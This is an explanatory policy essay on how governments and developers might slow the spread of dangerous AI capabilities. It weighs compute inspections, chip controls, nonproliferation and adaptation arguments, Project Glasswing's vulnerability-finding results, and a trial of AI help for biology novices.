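Some of the necessary checks need no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Each data centre would also keep a register of the work its chips had done. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work and check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a secret training run.

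Another proposal is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange adjustments to its weights, which takes far more data than sending a written answer. If a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes one byte, a full set is a terabyte, while a 1,000-word answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The group could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

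This works only while 128 chips are too few to train a dangerous model. If training one took 10,000 chips at first and that number fell by a factor of 3 each year, 128 would be enough after about four years. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, 128 would be enough after a little under two years. Inspectors would then have to reduce the size of the groups of chips or check what each group was doing.

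More automatic checks are further from being ready. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Even if nobody did, most of the software's flags could be wrong. If 100 of a cloud company's 10,000 jobs were training runs, a 5% error rate would mean correctly flagging 95 of them and wrongly flagging 495 other jobs.

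Chips that securely count their own operations would give better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Over those five and a half to eight years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of at least 420 if it fell 3× a year, and at least 34 if it fell 1.9× a year. By the time inspectors could rely on such chips, many of today's dangerous capabilities might no longer need a large cluster.

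### Cost, enforcement and power

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the main objections to strict control in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They point out that even nuclear nonproliferation, which can rely on control of enriched uranium, has taken decades of diplomacy, permanent inspections and sometimes military confrontation. Controls on AI would also be very burdensome, and would lose their effect faster because rivals can match frontier capabilities within months.

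They also object that a ban on releasing a model burdens its developer and honest users for crimes that someone else would commit. The most dangerous abilities are often useful for legitimate work, so the loss could be large. Barnett's plan avoids part of this loss by letting people keep using existing models, but society would still go without whatever benefits the prohibited models would have brought.

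Enforcement would have to reach other countries too. Barnett accepts that states may refuse intrusive inspections, especially at military sites, and that leaders might have to threaten force against a country that broke the agreement. As a precedent, he cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those treaties show that rivals can accept inspections, but AI inspectors, unlike START's, would have to look for smaller targets each year as training costs fall.

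Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest objection concerns government power. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would need to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control what researchers publish or where they work. As each control became less effective, officials would have a reason to seek a stronger one. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters to say in advance where they would stop. The June 2026 order against Fable makes this worry plausible, since officials forced a company to withdraw two models without explaining the danger in detail. Lawfare adds that a licensing system focused on releases can miss serious risks from models that companies use internally.

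These objections are most persuasive against permanent control of a capability whose cost is falling quickly, and weaker against temporary measures aimed at the largest training runs, which few developers carry out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider chip export controls a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time if governments did it well.

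### Nonproliferation and adaptation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for indefinitely keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, by keeping track of where the chips are and stopping smugglers. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and prevent customers from misusing their models.

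The plan relies on chips because more compute generally produces more capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. This correlation supports using chip controls to limit who can reach the frontier, but it doesn't show that a fixed capability will remain expensive. A cluster far too small to train a frontier model can still train one that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

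In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner bases her reply on this difference. A rule about the frontier can follow the largest training runs as they grow, but a rule against helping a novice attack a power grid has to keep working as the cost of training a model with that ability collapses. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment each year. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so in that case the authorities would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land.

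Toner proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can see from the leading models what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the delay to prepare. They might train power grid operators, build better defensive software or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers these as examples of the scale of effort needed.

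Toner still favours some restrictions. She values the current delay before open-weight models match private frontier models, and she thinks chip export controls could limit how many countries and companies can compete at the frontier. She also wants better tests of what new models can do, because earlier warning gives people more time to prepare, just as a later release does.

Toner's plan could fail if several new threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly improved models that people had already downloaded. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when Zhipu greatly improved its GLM model in two months without changing the base model. She acknowledges that critical infrastructure may also take too long to repair.

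Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy to help decide what to prepare. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds. For an attack on a power grid, better detection of intruders could deter some attackers, defensive AI could stop others, and spare equipment with a rapid repair plan could shorten the blackout.

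Their categories fit a simple formula:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *d*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds and *d* is the average damage from a success. If cheaper models quadruple the number of attempts, society can keep expected harm constant by halving both *p* and *d*. This is less comforting when a single success could kill millions, because nobody can wait to see whether the average comes out right.

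Toner has the better argument about permanent control, because the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling. But Hendrycks and colleagues identify a weakness in relying on preparation. They point out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades, because a system has to run without interruption or its software company has gone out of business. A six-month delay will not solve that problem. Where operators can't repair a system in time, they need other protection, such as disconnecting it from the internet or preparing to run it by hand.

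### When a better model helps defenders

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to decide what governments should allow to spread. If a technology favours defence, they would let it spread widely. If it favours offence, they would restrict it when it could cause a catastrophe, but they consider the choice debatable when the harm would be local.

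They think AI often favours offence in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A pathogen can spread faster than researchers can develop a treatment, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. But they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about software. For years, free programs have found flaws at a scale no person could match, and they have become mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the early days of the internet, though, teenagers could briefly shut down major websites before defences improved.

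The leading developers have the strongest models, so they could help protect everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could offer tools that detect attacks by people with weaker models. Even if an attacker's model were equally good, a large developer could run far more copies of its own. The developers' advantage would be greatest against individuals and smallest against rich states whose models are close to the frontier.

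Developers may have little commercial reason to provide this protection, so Pilz and colleagues expect governments to pay for some of it. The defensive system might need access to private networks or permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from online manipulation could mean reading their private messages, which many people would reasonably refuse.

A better model also speeds up only part of the defender's work. Suppose finding a flaw takes one month, while checking it, writing a fix and getting users to install it takes five. A model that finds the flaw in a day cuts the total from six months to five. If attackers get a similar model after four months, they still have a month to use the flaw.

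### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders this kind of advantage on 7 April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public because no company had safeguards good enough for a broad release.

Seven months later, the search had produced far more reports than fixes. Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports from the ledger, which left 5,276 entries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 217 of these as fixed, 4,866 as reported to the software's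 maintainers, and 193 as not yet reported. Only about 4% were therefore marked as fixed.

That figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted published repairs for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws. The dashboard's higher count includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Even by that count, only about 12% of the reported flaws had a published repair. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so each has an interest in how people judge the project.

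Neither count includes the flaws Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products, where the results look better. In a May update, Anthropic said that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. Techzine reports that customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Large companies can assign paid engineers to their own code, while an open-source project may depend on a few maintainers to handle hundreds of unsolicited reports.

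Checking the reports is a large part of the difficulty. Anthropic said in October that its search of open-source software had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and that its staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, judged that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

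The head start was too short for this work. The open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills within four months, and by 8 September Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 repairs, though many of the other reports were recent and maintainers had had little time to respond. Even a published repair protects only the users who install it, and it can show attackers where to look, as in the test where GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's repairs into attacks.

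Garrity found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this to mean that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that attackers had easier options, or that nobody has yet noticed other attacks. The number of attacks Glasswing prevented is unclear, but the evidence shows that early access helps most when defenders have people to check and fix what the model finds. Paying for that work would probably do more for open-source software than another large batch of unverified reports.

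### A trial with biology novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in biology is more reassuring, although it comes from older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

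The result matters because models had already done very well on written tests. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some models without safeguards beat experts on many virology benchmarks. Toner quotes OpenAI describing its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A beginner who gets a correct answer still has to carry out the procedure, notice what went wrong and try again.

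A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit. Suppose it had two equal groups and half of the unaided novices could complete a task. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate to about 72%. A smaller improvement could easily be mistaken for chance but still matter if many people attempted the task.

The strongest models of December 2026 are well ahead of those in the trial, and they might be better at working out why an experiment failed or guiding someone through a long procedure. Only a new trial with current models could settle whether that would make up for a novice's lack of practical skill. The original trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has that skill.

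The result also doesn't cover the models that anyone can download today. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so they probably caught up with the models in the trial around the start of 2026 and have improved since. Governments therefore have good reason to guard against the later steps of an attack now rather than wait for a new trial. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA better, tracking dangerous materials more closely, and having trusted experts try to defeat these controls to find gaps. These measures help against any attacker, whether or not they use AI.

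### Which measures slow which route

An actor who wants a capability will take the quickest route available. The time to obtain it is therefore

*t* = min(*t*ᵣ, *t*ₐ, *t*ₛ, *t*ₒ)

where the four terms are the waits for retraining, distillation, theft and open release. Suppose that a criminal group with $100,000 would need 3.2 years to retrain a model, but a comparable open-weight one will appear in six months. Doubling the time needed for retraining then gains nothing. Delaying the open release by a year could triple the group's wait, provided that it can't steal or distil the model sooner.

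The table gives rough delays based on the rates and lags measured so far.

| Measure | Route it mainly slows | How long it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold with inspections | Retraining | About four years at 3× a year, or two at 10×, until a 10,000-chip job fits on 128 chips |
| Chip export controls | Retraining by states and large companies | Possibly years at the frontier, but less for an older capability |
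| Account checks and hidden reasoning | Distillation | Until distillers adapt or find another teacher |
| Stronger security for weights | Theft | About six months if a similar open-weight model follows |
| Keeping weights private | Open release | Until another capable developer publishes, recently about six months |

Chip controls do most to slow actors who need large clusters, such as a state trying to reach the frontier. They also limit how many copies of a stolen or downloaded model an actor can run. But they do little to stop a small group from running one copy, because the group can rent a server or buy a few chips.

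Security and restrictions on distillation matter most when a model is new and nobody has published an equivalent. They would matter more if open-weight developers agreed to wait before releasing models with a particular dangerous ability. For a one-year delay, every company able to release such a model in that time would have to cooperate, including companies in China. There are far fewer of these companies than people who might misuse the model, but the delay would end if even one company refused.

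Preparation doesn't depend on that cooperation, and it works however an attacker gets a model. Once users have patched a software flaw, an attacker can't exploit it with a stolen model, a downloaded one or one trained from scratch.
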